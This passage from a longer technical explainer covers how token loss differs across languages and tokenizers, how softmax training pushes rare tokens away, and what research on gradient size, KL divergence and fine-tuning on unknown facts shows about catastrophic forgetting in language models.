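The model gives the Spanish word a probability of about one in 150 and the Galician word about one in 1,100. Yet a rule that masks every token with a loss above 4.6 nats removes the Spanish word and keeps all of the Galician one. The rule keeps any token with a probability of at least 1 per cent, so it can keep every token of a three-token word whose probability is only one in a million.

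The same distortion affects averages. If a model had the same mean token loss in English and Yoruba, then with Qwen 3's tokenizer its loss per word would be 2.3 times as high in Yoruba. *The Script Tax* (2026) therefore converts token loss into bits per character:

bits per character = (mean token loss in nats ÷ ln 2) × (number of tokens ÷ number of characters)

In the example above, this gives 0.90 for "derechos" and 1.26 for "dereitos".

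Words and bytes are also imperfect units. A single Kazakh or Azerbaijani word with a chain of suffixes can correspond to a whole English clause, as Ibrahimzade and Tabasaransky (2026) explain in *Cross-Lingual Transfer and Parameter-Efficient Adaptation in the Turkic Language Family*. In the usual encoding, a Hindi letter takes three bytes and an unaccented Latin letter takes one, so loss per byte makes Hindi look easier. The fairest way to compare languages is by total loss on sentences with the same meaning.

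Longer tokens don't always make prediction easier. *TokEval* (2026) found that more splitting went with higher loss per byte on the 31 languages in a model's training data, but with lower loss per byte on other languages. When the tokenizer fell back on bytes or very short pieces, the model's predictions had high entropy but were well calibrated. When it produced longer tokens, the model predicted them as it would in whichever trained language they resembled. Resemblance to a related language can create hard tokens in the same way. For example, a Galician word made of Spanish-looking pieces could lead to confident wrong predictions, with high loss and low entropy. Splitting a word into shorter pieces can also hide hard tokens from a threshold.

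### Adding new vocabulary

A developer can avoid some of the splitting by adding whole words or missing characters to the vocabulary. Each new token needs an embedding, a vector that represents it in the model's input, and an output vector, which the model uses to predict it. Some models use the same vector for both, which is called weight tying.

To predict the next token, the model summarises the text so far in a vector h. The score of token i is the dot product of h with the token's output vector wᵢ. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

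pᵢ = exp(h·wᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(h·wⱼ)

A new token has no trained vector, so its initial loss depends on how the developer initializes that vector. Xiao and colleagues added characters from the Pacific languages to Whisper's vocabulary and started each new embedding at the average of all the existing ones. The new token's score is then the average of all the existing scores, and its probability can be no higher than 1/(N + 1), where N is the size of the old vocabulary. If the old vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the new token's loss is at least 11.8 nats. It is usually higher, because most tokens are very improbable in any given context.

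Another choice is to start the new token's output vector as the average of only the output vectors of the pieces it replaces. Its starting loss is then roughly the average of the losses those pieces would have at that position. If "der" has a loss of 3.0 nats there, and "eit" and "os", which rarely begin a word, have 11.5 each, the new token "dereitos" starts at about 8.7 nats. This is still higher than the total loss of 7.0 nats for the three pieces in sequence, so the whole-word token has an advantage only after training.

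Initializing the new token with small random numbers gives it a score near zero. If the likely existing tokens have scores around 15, the new token's probability is negligible. But if the highest-scoring existing token has a score of −5, the new token is about 150 times as likely as that one, which makes the model's old predictions worse before any training.

Xiao and colleagues did not compare starting values, so their error rates don't show how much the new characters contributed. But the arithmetic shows that adding vocabulary can turn a word with no token above the threshold into a single token far above it. A rule that masks high-loss tokens would then prevent the model from learning to output the new token at all.

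### How training pushes rare tokens away

Rare tokens can be hard to learn even when they are already in the vocabulary. Turumtaev (2025), in *Stop Jostling*, traces part of the problem to the softmax. Each training step with learning rate η changes the output vectors as follows:

correct token: w ← w + η(1 − p)h

every other token: wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηpᵢh

The first update moves the correct token's vector towards the current context. The second moves every other vector away from that context, which Turumtaev calls marginalisation. His example is a prompt about who recorded "Don't Worry, Be Happy". The answer, "Bobby", should become more likely and "Bob" less likely, since people often misattribute the song to Bob Marley. Training also pushes "cat" away, although the example contains no information about cats.

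A single push is tiny because it is proportional to the token's probability, but the pushes add up. Suppose a token is correct once in a million positions and the model gives it an average probability of one in a million elsewhere. The nearly one million weak pushes then total about as much as the one strong pull. Because the pushes come from every kind of context, they tend to move all rare tokens in a similar direction, regardless of meaning.

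Turumtaev's remedy, thresholding, leaves a wrong token out of the softmax if its score is more than a set margin below the correct token's. With a margin of 1, this leaves out wrong tokens with less than 37 per cent of the correct token's probability. The correct token always stays in the loss, however improbable it is, so thresholding does not suppress hard tokens.

He tested it on an 800,000-parameter model that predicts Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. To simulate a rare language, he took a random 2 per cent of the training sentences and replaced each character with its own new token, so the second language had the same spelling and grammar as the first but shared no tokens with it.

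| Training | Accuracy, common language (%) | Accuracy, rare language (%) | Perplexity, rare language | Same, with best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.9 | 31.5 | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| Thresholding, margin 1 | 53.0 | 37.1 | 17.3 | 9.5 |
| Margin 0.6 and separate vectors | 52.7 | 48.7 | 19.9 | 6.2 |

The second change, "separate vectors", is to store each token's vector separately. Otherwise, the optimiser's running average of past gradients can keep moving a token's vector after the threshold has exempted it. Together, the two changes brought accuracy in the rare language close to that in the common one. They also led the model to represent the same letter similarly in both languages, although it never saw a translation.

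However, perplexity in the rare language nearly doubled, with mean loss rising from 2.4 to 3.0 nats, even though the model got more characters right. This happened because exempted tokens keep more probability than they should. Dividing all the scores by a constant, called the temperature, corrects this.

The equations apply to any model trained with a full softmax, but the benefit may not be as large in other settings. In a version of the small model without weight tying, standard training reached 37.3 per cent accuracy in the rare language, and thresholding raised it only to 37.8. Many large models don't tie their weights. Turumtaev also trained from scratch, on an artificial language with an exact counterpart for every character. Galician shares most of its letters and word pieces with Spanish and Portuguese, so few of its tokens are rare in this sense. Marginalisation is more likely to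 matter for languages with their own script and for newly added tokens.

### Recurring patterns and isolated facts

Much of Galician is easier to learn than Halvorsby's birthplace, even if it is hard at first, because the same words and endings recur. Article 1 alone contains "e", meaning "and", four times. The ending "-ade" in "dignidade" also appears in "facultade", "dificultade" and "oportunidade", where Spanish has "-ad". Learning the pattern in one word can lower the loss on the others.

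Models can apply such patterns to words they have never seen. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested models on invented words in four languages, such as the Spanish-looking "troplema", whose plural should be "troplemas". The models did worst in Catalan. A language's number of speakers predicted accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did, which suggests that models need enough text to learn even regular patterns.

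Repetition also lets a model learn from easier tokens. Near the start of a text, while the model still predicts Spanish, "e" might have a probability of 0.005 and a loss of 5.3 nats. Later, after many Galician words, the probability might be 0.2 and the loss 1.6. A loss threshold of 4.6 masks the first occurrence and keeps the later one, and training on the later one can make the first easier too. By contrast, if "Par" is hard every time Halvorsby's birthplace appears, masking it removes the only token that distinguishes Paramaribo from other towns.

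Vocabulary falls between these cases. The Galician word for sulphur is "xofre", which a model might partly predict from the Portuguese "enxofre" but hardly from the Spanish "azufre". Unlike "e", "xofre" may appear in only a handful of training sentences, so masking it could leave the model no other chance to learn it.

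## Why fitting hard tokens can change a model so much

A token's loss is only loosely related to how much training on it changes the model, and the size of that change is only loosely related to how much it damages what the model already knew. The argument for suppressing a hard word such as "xofre" therefore needs checking on two points: whether training on it changes the model more than training on an easy word does, and whether larger changes do more damage.

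### The gradient of a single token

If zᵢ is the score the model gives token i before the softmax, and y is the correct token, the loss is

L = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiating with respect to each score gives

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ

where q is a one-hot target, a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Training raises a score whose gradient is negative and lowers the others.

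In the earlier example, where the model expected "ball", the gradient is −0.999 for "truncated", +0.98 for "ball" and +0.001 for each of the nineteen other tokens. Its norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) is 1.40. If the model had spread its probability evenly over a thousand tokens, the loss would be the same 6.9 nats, but the norm would be only 1.00.

For a correct token with probability p, the norm lies between about 1 − p and √2 × (1 − p), so it never exceeds √2, or about 1.41. It reaches the upper end when all the remaining probability is on one wrong token. At the same loss, the norm can therefore be up to about 41 per cent larger when the model confidently predicts a wrong token than when it is uncertain.

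Because of this ceiling, a hard token has less influence on the update than on the loss. In the batch of nine tokens with a probability of 0.9 and one with 0.001, the hard token has 66 times the loss of an easy one but only about ten times the gradient. It accounts for 88 per cent of the total loss and about 53 per cent of the summed gradient norms.

A word split into several tokens can even have a larger total gradient than a single token with a higher loss. The single token "derechos" has a loss of 5.0 nats and a gradient norm of at least 0.99. The three tokens of "dereitos" each have a loss below a threshold of 4.6 nats, but their gradient norms add up to at least 2.6. If those three gradients point in similar directions, masking tokens above the threshold removes "derechos" but keeps "dereitos", which has the larger total gradient.

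To find the update to the weights, a program follows the gradient back through the network by the chain rule:

gradient for the parameters = Jᵀ(p − q)

The Jacobian, J, measures how much each score would change if each parameter changed slightly. In the output layer, the resulting update pulls on the correct token's vector and pushes on all the others, as Turumtaev describes. The layers below receive Σᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ)wᵢ, which is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the correct token's vector. Since J depends on the text and on the model's current parameters, two tokens with the same probability can change the parameters by different amounts.

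### From the loss to a limit on forgetting

Prashant and colleagues build on this gradient to prove a limit on how much a model can forget in one training step. If η is the learning rate and L the average loss of the batch, then

rise in old-task loss ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

Because η is tiny, the first term dominates, so a batch with four times the loss has about twice the limit.

The theorem assumes that the inputs and parameters stay within fixed bounds and that the network's activation functions have bounded first and second derivatives. It also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the update rule given in the first section. Under these assumptions there are three constants that hold throughout training: M limits the Jacobian, G limits the gradient of any token's log-probability, and H limits the curvature of that log-probability. The proof then runs as follows:

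1. The average rise in old-task loss cannot exceed the largest change in log-probability for any single old example.
2. For a small step, that change is η times the dot product of two gradients, the old example's and the batch's, plus a curvature term. A dot product is never larger than the product of the norms, so the change is at most ηG‖g‖ + ½η²H‖g‖², where g is the batch gradient.
3. The gradient of one training token has a norm of at most M‖p − q‖. Pinsker's inequality says that ‖p − q‖ is at most √(2 × KL(q‖p)). KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).
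4. This divergence is never larger than the token's loss, and with a one-hot target the two are equal. Averaging over the batch gives ‖g‖ ≤ M√(2L).
5. Substituting this into step 2 gives the theorem, with C₁ = √2 × GM and C₂ = HM².

The paper does not estimate the constants. Its stated purpose is to motivate a learning-rate schedule that takes smaller steps on high-loss batches, not to show that the limit is tight.

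### How loose the limit is

We can check step 3 against the exact gradient norm of a one-hot target, which Prashant and colleagues do not do. The figures below come from the two formulas, not from an experiment.

| Probability of the correct token | Loss (nats) | Largest possible norm, √2 × (1 − p) | Limit from Pinsker, √(2 × loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 1.18 |
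| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.27 | 2.15 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.40 | 3.03 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1.41 | 3.72 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 1.41 | 4.29 |

When a token's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, Pinsker's limit rises by 73 per cent, while the largest possible gradient norm rises by 11 per cent. Once the loss exceeds 1 nat, √2 is a tighter limit than Pinsker's and does not grow with the loss. The paper uses √2 for the old example's gradient but not for the training token's.

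The premise therefore holds when comparing easy tokens with hard ones, since the largest possible norm is nine times as large at a probability of 0.1 as at 0.9, but not when comparing hard tokens with very hard ones.

Very hard tokens can still cause more change over a whole run because they take longer to learn. Raising a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 increases its log-odds by 4.4, while starting from 0.001 increases them by 9.1. Since the gradient at each step is limited, the second token needs roughly twice as much updating in total.

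An upper limit also can't show that high loss causes forgetting. Step 2 of the proof replaces a dot product with its largest possible value. If the two gradients are perpendicular, a small step hardly changes the loss on the old example, and if they point the same way, the step lowers it.

An equation by Ren and Sutherland, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies to the first token of a model's response, keeps the direction. When a model trains on token y in context x, its log-probabilities in another context x′ change by approximately

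−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

Here G is p − q, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes as supplying the energy and direction of the change. K measures how similarly the parameters affect the scores in the two contexts, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. Prashant and colleagues' limit holds even for the worst possible K. If K is close to zero, training on even a very hard token has almost no effect on the old context, which may be why models can learn random identifiers with little forgetting.

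### What happened when gradients were smaller

Gradient clipping partly tests whether gradient size matters. If the norm of a batch's gradient exceeds a set maximum, clipping scales the gradient down to that maximum and keeps its direction. Prashant and colleagues normally used a maximum of 1, and tried lower maximums on the invented authors. Before training, the models scored 53.5 and 52.8 per cent on the new facts.

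| Maximum norm | Qwen3-4B, new facts (%) | Qwen3-4B, mean change on old tests | Llama-3-8B, new facts (%) | Llama-3-8B, mean change on old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| 0.1 | 82.3 | −8.4 | 83.0 | −10.1 |
| 0.01 | 81.8 | −8.3 | 82.5 | −8.5 |
| 0.001 | 71.8 | −7.1 | 78.0 | −3.6 |
| 0.0001 | 58.5 | −4.6 | 62.8 | −0.4 |

Lowering the maximum from 1 to 0.01 reduced Qwen3-4B's forgetting by only 1.3 points. Tighter clipping reduced forgetting further but also prevented much of the learning. At a maximum of 0.001, however, Llama-3-8B kept 83 per cent of its gain on the new facts with 40 per cent of the forgetting, so Prashant and colleagues' conclusion that clipping does not help is a little too sweeping for that model.

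One likely reason for the weak effect is the optimiser. The experiments used AdamW rather than plain SGD. For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and apart from a separate term that shrinks the weights, its step is

step = η × m ÷ (√v + ε)

If every gradient becomes a hundred times smaller, m and √v both shrink by the same factor, so the step hardly changes. The exception is when gradients are so small that ε, the constant that prevents division by zero (usually 10⁻⁸), is no longer negligible next to √v.

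In a model with 4 billion parameters, a gradient norm of 0.01 corresponds to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per parameter, if all parameters have gradients of similar size. ε then shortens the step by about 6 per cent at a norm of 0.01, 39 per cent at 0.001 and 86 per cent at 0.0001. This rough calculation matches the point in the table where both learning and forgetting start to fall quickly. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their theory for SGD and their experiments with AdamW, but do not explain the clipping results.

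AdamW may therefore have undone most of the clipping, which makes the experiment a poor test of the theorem. It still tests the narrower idea that forgetting comes from a few high-loss batches with unusually large gradients. Forgetting barely fell, which is evidence against that idea if nearly every batch's gradient norm exceeded the maximum of 0.01, because clipping would then have made those norms equal. Hard tokens could still have dominated the direction of the gradient within each batch.

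### Perplexity, weight change and damage

Experiments that vary the training text give more direct evidence about hard tokens. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, fine-tuned models on 374 Python problems from the MBPP dataset, using three versions of the answers: the original human-written answers, the model's rephrasing of them, and correct answers the model wrote itself. They then tested the models on mathematics, science questions and database queries.

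Most of their experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. The norm of that addition measures how much training has changed the weights.

| Training answers | Mean perplexity for Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, weight change | Llama 3 8B, other tasks (%) | Gemma 2 2B, weight change | Gemma 2 2B, other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4.83 | 17.75 | −34.7 | 5.69 | −38.2 |
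| Rephrased | 1.69 | 7.31 | −5.3 | 5.78 | −3.2 |
| Model's own | 1.16 | 6.53 | +3.1 | 4.03 | −8.1 |
| Human-written, hard tokens masked | not given | 0.55 | −0.2 | 0.45 | +0.4 |

The changes on other tasks are relative to the original scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 72.6 per cent to 18.5 per cent after training on the human-written answers.

For Llama 3 8B, higher perplexity went with more damage. The order was the same on competition mathematics, where answers with mean perplexities of 2.45, 2.11 and 1.34 led to changes of −14.1, −1.1 and +0.3 per cent. But perplexity alone does not predict the amount of damage, since the rephrased mathematics answers had a higher perplexity than the rephrased Python answers and did less harm.

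Human and model answers also differ in style, layout and the steps they include. The experiment in the last row of the table removes that difference by using the human text and masking tokens with a perplexity above 2.5 (a loss of 0.92 nats). This masked about a fifth to a quarter of the tokens and prevented almost all the damage. When Wu and colleagues masked a random quarter instead, Llama 3 8B declined by 40.4 per cent, so for that model it mattered which tokens they masked. Gemma 2 2B declined by 8.6 per cent with random masking, compared with 38.2 per cent without any masking, so much of the benefit for that model did not depend on choosing hard tokens.

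The hardest tokens were not always the most harmful. On the Python problems, masking only the 6 per cent of tokens with a probability below 0.001 cut Gemma 2 2B's decline from 38 per cent to 3 per cent. On mathematics, judging by the paper's scores, masking tokens below the same threshold reduced the decline only from about 37 per cent to 34 per cent, while masking all tokens with a probability below 0.04 reduced it to about 7 per cent. The mathematics result is consistent with the gradient's ceiling, since moderately hard tokens produce gradients almost as large as the hardest ones do and are more numerous.

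Perplexity explains the damage better than the size of the weight change does. Training on rephrased answers and training on human-written answers moved Gemma 2 2B's weights almost equally far, but one reduced its performance on other tasks by 3 per cent and the other by 38 per cent. Training Llama 3 8B on its own answers moved its weights twelve times as far as training it on masked human answers, and neither run did noticeable harm.

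Wu and colleagues also limited the weight change directly, training Llama 3 8B on unmasked human answers with two standard restraints. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. The three runs they report had weight changes between 0.54 and 0.75, close to the 0.55 of the masked run, but performance on other tasks fell by between 3.5 and 11.2 per cent. The run with the smallest weight change lost the most. They conclude that the size of the weight change does not fully explain the harm hard tokens do.

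Small differences between individual runs may be noise. A fourth run, which penalised changes in the model's predictions, had a reported weight change of zero but still improved by 2.2 per cent on the target task. Either rounding hid a small change in the weights, or differences of about two per cent are within the noise. The losses of 9 and 11 per cent are much larger than noise of that size.

Wu and colleagues also examined the effective rank of the updates, roughly the number of independent directions in which the weights move. Human-written answers produced updates of higher effective rank, which the researchers attribute to hard tokens requiring adjustments in more directions.

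The learning rate also had a large effect. Training on unmasked human answers lowered Llama 3 8B's performance on other tasks by 34.7 per cent at a rate of 0.00002, but by only 1.6 per cent at 0.0000001. The lower rate also gave a better result on the Python problems, where the higher rate made the model worse. The models could already solve many of these problems, so the hard tokens probably came mostly from unfamiliar ways of writing an answer. The results are therefore weak evidence about new names, which a model cannot learn without fitting some hard tokens.

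### Changes in predictions

Another way to measure how much a model has changed is to compare its predictions before and after training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, measured on prompts from the new task:

KL(before‖after) = Σ p_before(v) × ln(p_before(v) ÷ p_after(v))

In a comparison with SFT, reinforcement learning (RL) reached similar scores on new tasks with much less forgetting. In RL, a model generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. To find out why RL caused less forgetting, the researchers trained a small network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different sets of predictions could achieve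 a perfect score.

They then measured how well various quantities predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing, using R², the share of the variation that a fitted curve explains.

| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(before‖after) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(after‖before) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |

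One weight measure gave more importance to parameters that strongly affected the old predictions, but its R² was still only 0.58. In language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71.

To test cause and effect, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence, then used them for SFT. The network forgot even less than it did with RL, so RL's advantage came from the predictions the network learned, not from the training method.

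The even-digit task allowed the network to choose the correct labels it already favoured, but a hard token with only one correct answer leaves less room for this. Tobin Halvorsby, for example, has one birthplace. Suppose training raises "Par" from a probability of 0.002 to 0.9 and shrinks all the alternatives in proportion, which is the smallest change that achieves this. The KL divergence at that token is then 2.28 nats. It would be 0.51 if "Par" had started at 0.5, 1.76 if it had started at 0.1 and 2.30 if it had started at 0.0001. Like the gradient, the divergence differs greatly between easy and hard tokens but barely differs between hard and very hard ones.

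Other experiments have found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* reports a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. One small Llama model's performance on other tasks fell by 34.6 per cent after training that produced a KL divergence of 39, but by only 24.2 per cent after training on a different task that produced a divergence of 1,255.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the idea on new knowledge by training models on invented news stories that changed facts about known entities, and separately on biomedical documents. For the news stories, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting ranged from 0.22 to 0.54 across models and tests. For the biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation is based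 on only a handful of training methods, so even the signs are uncertain.

Adding a penalty on KL divergence also had mixed results. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on difficult mathematics by 25 points, and the penalty reduced that drop only to 22. In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the penalty reduced the drop from 13 points to 1. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the 7B model's score on a broad reasoning test by less than two points, so no single measure of how much the model changed could predict both its mathematics and reasoning results.

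In theory, the link between divergence on the new task and forgetting can vary because the divergence that directly limits forgetting is on old prompts. That divergence is hard to measure without a full list of what the model could do. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that limiting divergence on the new task prevents forgetting only if the new data is close enough to the old. *CRAFT* (2026) reaches a similar result for a method that keeps part of the model separate for each task. In its analysis, divergence on the new task is connected to divergence on old prompts only through a factor that compares how sensitive the old and new outputs are to the update. Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack an explanation for why larger shifts on the new task disrupt old knowledge.

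### One surprising word at a time

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of individual hard tokens. They had Google's Gemini write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of twelve keywords for a colour, place, job or food. One text associates joy with the colour vermilion. In a separate run for each text, they inserted the text into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches of eight examples, then tested the model on other prompts about the same theme.

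After learning that joy is vermilion, the model also began to describe polluted water, sand and human skin as vermilion. Sun and colleagues call this priming, and measure it by how many times more likely the keyword, here "vermilion", becomes in the other prompts. When the keyword replaces a correct answer, priming is also a form of forgetting.

The keyword's probability before training predicted priming more consistently than the other seven properties measured, including the loss on the whole text. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 caused priming, while more probable ones caused very little. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Each keyword occurred in 110 different texts, so the result does not simply reflect some words being rarer than others.

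This is the best evidence that learning a hard token can itself damage old predictions. The threshold is difficult to explain by the size of one gradient, which hardly changes between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001. The longer training that very hard tokens need could contribute, and large changes to individual parameters also seem to. Two remedies together reduced priming by 50 to 95 per cent, and one of them was to discard the largest parameter updates.

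The damage was also selective. Learning about vermilion affected prompts about colours far more than prompts about countries or jobs.

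## Which old facts are lost when new ones are learned

Fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers damages some old facts much more than others, as fine-tuning on the text about vermilion does. The facts most at risk are those about names that resemble the new names and those the model had learned only weakly before fine-tuning.

### Learning unknown facts

Much of this research starts from Gekhman and colleagues, who separate known facts from unknown ones by prompting the model repeatedly. A fact is firmly known if the model's top answer is correct with all ten prompts, partly known if it is correct with only some of them, and weakly known if the correct answer appears only among the random samples. In their data, 24 per cent of the facts were firmly known and 23 per cent partly known.

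They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts, then tested it on questions about other subjects. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it could answer most of the known training questions but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it could answer all of them, but its test accuracy had fallen, and it fell further when the training set contained more unknown facts.

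Removing the unknown facts from the training set barely changed peak performance but prevented most of the later decline. A developer can therefore avoid most of the damage by filtering out unknown facts or stopping early, but the model then learns few or none of the new facts.

The overall score understates how large the damage can be, because it includes questions the model could never answer. The table groups the test questions by how reliably the model could answer them before fine-tuning. Each cell gives accuracy at the peak and after 50 passes.

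| Test facts | Trained only on unknown facts (%) | Trained only on firmly known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Firmly known | 95.6 → 55.8 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| Partly known | 52.9 → 36.6 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| Weakly known | 6.5 → 12.2 | 9.0 → 8.5 |
| Unknown | 0.6 → 3.2 | 0.6 → 0.7 |

After learning thousands of unknown facts, the model could answer just over half of the questions it had previously answered correctly with every prompt.

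Across all their training sets, Gekhman and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far. The formula explains 86 per cent of the variation. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers overall accuracy by about four points.

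The damage also spread to kinds of question that were not in the training data, although the coefficient of U was smaller there, at −3.0. So learning where an obscure village is can slightly worsen a model's answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as a change in behaviour, in which the model learns to give answers that its knowledge does not support.

They also replaced the answer to every unknown training question with "I don't know". With half the training set unknown, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8 per cent between the peak and the fiftieth pass. With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent. But the replacement removes both the new facts and the practice in guessing, so we can't tell from this which of them caused the decline.

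### Rapid damage in a small model

Zucchet and colleagues found that a model can lose old facts before it learns new ones. Their model had 44 million parameters and had learned the biographies of 64,000 invented people. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within roughly the first hundred steps, when it had still learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the training data reduced the final loss of accuracy but did not prevent the initial collapse.

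When fine-tuning began, the model made confident but wrong predictions about the new people. Its loss on their attributes was above the no-knowledge baseline, so guessing by overall frequency would have worked better. Zucchet and colleagues think the model needs many steps to correct this overconfidence and damages its old knowledge in the meantime.

The damage might occur in attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens affect a prediction, or in the stored associations between names and attributes. The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning. To test the second possibility, a small network without attention was trained to link 8,192 random keys to 30 possible values, then taught new pairs. It showed the same rapid loss of old associations, so attention is not necessary for the effect.

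Fine-tuning on people who had already appeared in pretraining, by contrast, did not cause a rapid collapse. In this experiment, 120,000 of the people had appeared only rarely in pretraining, and the model initially got about half of their attributes right. Further training raised that to nearly 70 per cent. The training data probably contained many hard tokens, since the model initially got the other half wrong. This suggests that the novelty of the people matters as well as the difficulty of the answers, though the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different populations.

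### Firmly and weakly known facts

Kaplan and colleagues measured a 15-point fall on held-out known facts in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The fall disappeared when they left the unknown facts out of training. Two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, ended up 11 to 12 points below their scores after training on known facts alone.

All those held-out facts were firmly known. Accuracy fell more on partly known facts, from about 64 to 43 per cent in the small model and by 18 to 19 points in the two larger models.

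The results were different for weakly known facts. Before training, the small model answered about 15 to 17 per cent of them correctly. After training with unknown facts, it still answered about 14 per cent correctly, but after training on firmly known facts alone, which taught it no new facts, it answered only 4 or 5 per cent correctly. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easily recalled facts makes it harder for the model to retrieve weakly known ones.

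### Place names and random codes

To find out why learning new facts does so much damage, Kaplan and colleagues taught the small model invented facts of a single kind, each linking a place to a country. They made two sorts of place name:

- Name-like inventions recombine the tokens of real place names. "Bergadena", for example, joins the start of Bergamo to the end of Pasadena. The researchers discarded any result that matched a real place.
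- Random codes consist of "Loc_" and eight random hexadecimal digits, as in "Loc_fcfb46ee".

Each invented place was assigned a real country at random, with roughly the same number of places per country. The question, the possible answers and the training procedure were the same for both sorts of name. The number of facts ranged from a thousand to a million.

The model learned every new fact in both conditions and still answered at least 90 per cent of the known training questions correctly. But accuracy on held-out known facts fell 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places, compared with 0 to 4 points with random codes at every size.

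The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a name-like invention with tokens from random codes. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of each kind of name and those of real cities (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones). They also trained a simple classifier to estimate from a representation whether the name was a city. The last column shows the forgetting after the model had learned 10,000 facts.

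| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Estimated probability of being a city | Drop on held-out facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Name with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Name with one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Name-like invention | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Forgetting rose with overlap, the similarity between the representations of new and known names. This similarity was measured before fine-tuning, so training cannot have created it.

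They also tracked how far the representations of the held-out names moved during training. The average cosine distance from the starting point rose to about 0.05 in the first pass with both codes and name-like inventions. After that, it stayed at about 0.05 with the codes but rose to about 0.11 with the inventions.

### Capacity, guessing and difficulty

If the model ran out of capacity, codes and names should do similar damage, because a fact about either takes up similar space. Marek and colleagues estimate that modern language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is at least 3 billion bits for this model. Choosing one of 195 countries takes 7.6 bits, so storing the countries of a million places takes only about 7.6 million bits, or about 0.25% of that minimum.

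Pretraining may already have used all of the model's capacity, so that even a small addition would have to displace something. That could explain why the names did damage, but not why the codes did so little. However, the held-out questions were about real entities, so the codes might have displaced knowledge the test did not cover, such as knowledge of computer identifiers. Capacity clearly matters in the much smaller models that Marek and colleagues studied, where the larger ones forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

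A general habit of guessing does not easily explain the results either, because both conditions trained the model to answer the same number of questions whose answers it could not have learned beforehand. The model could still have learned to guess countries for names that sound like places, but not for codes, and then applied that habit to real places. This would also depend on the similarity between names, so the experiment does not separate it from interference between stored facts.

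Difficulty is harder to rule out. If the loss covers only the answer, the hard token in these facts is the country. The country is arbitrary, like Halvorsby's birthplace, so with 195 equally common countries the expected loss before training is at least ln 195, or 5.3 nats, for both kinds of name.

The actual starting losses for codes and names could still differ, and Kaplan and colleagues do not report them. "Bergadena" sounds Italian or Spanish, whereas a code suggests no country. If the model spreads its probability evenly across countries for a code but puts 90 per cent on one country for a name, its average loss is 5.3 nats for codes and 7.5 for names. This could matter because Sun and colleagues found that priming began at probabilities below about 0.001, or losses above 6.9 nats. The graded experiment has the same weakness, since the model may make more confident wrong guesses when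 an invented string looks more like a name.

Another part of the study provides a partial check. The researchers replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels styled like the codes, and trained on a million facts for each combination.

| Answer | Drop with name-like places (points) | Drop with random codes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real country | 38 | 4 |
| Invented country name | 38 | 4 |
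| Random label | 41 | 4 |

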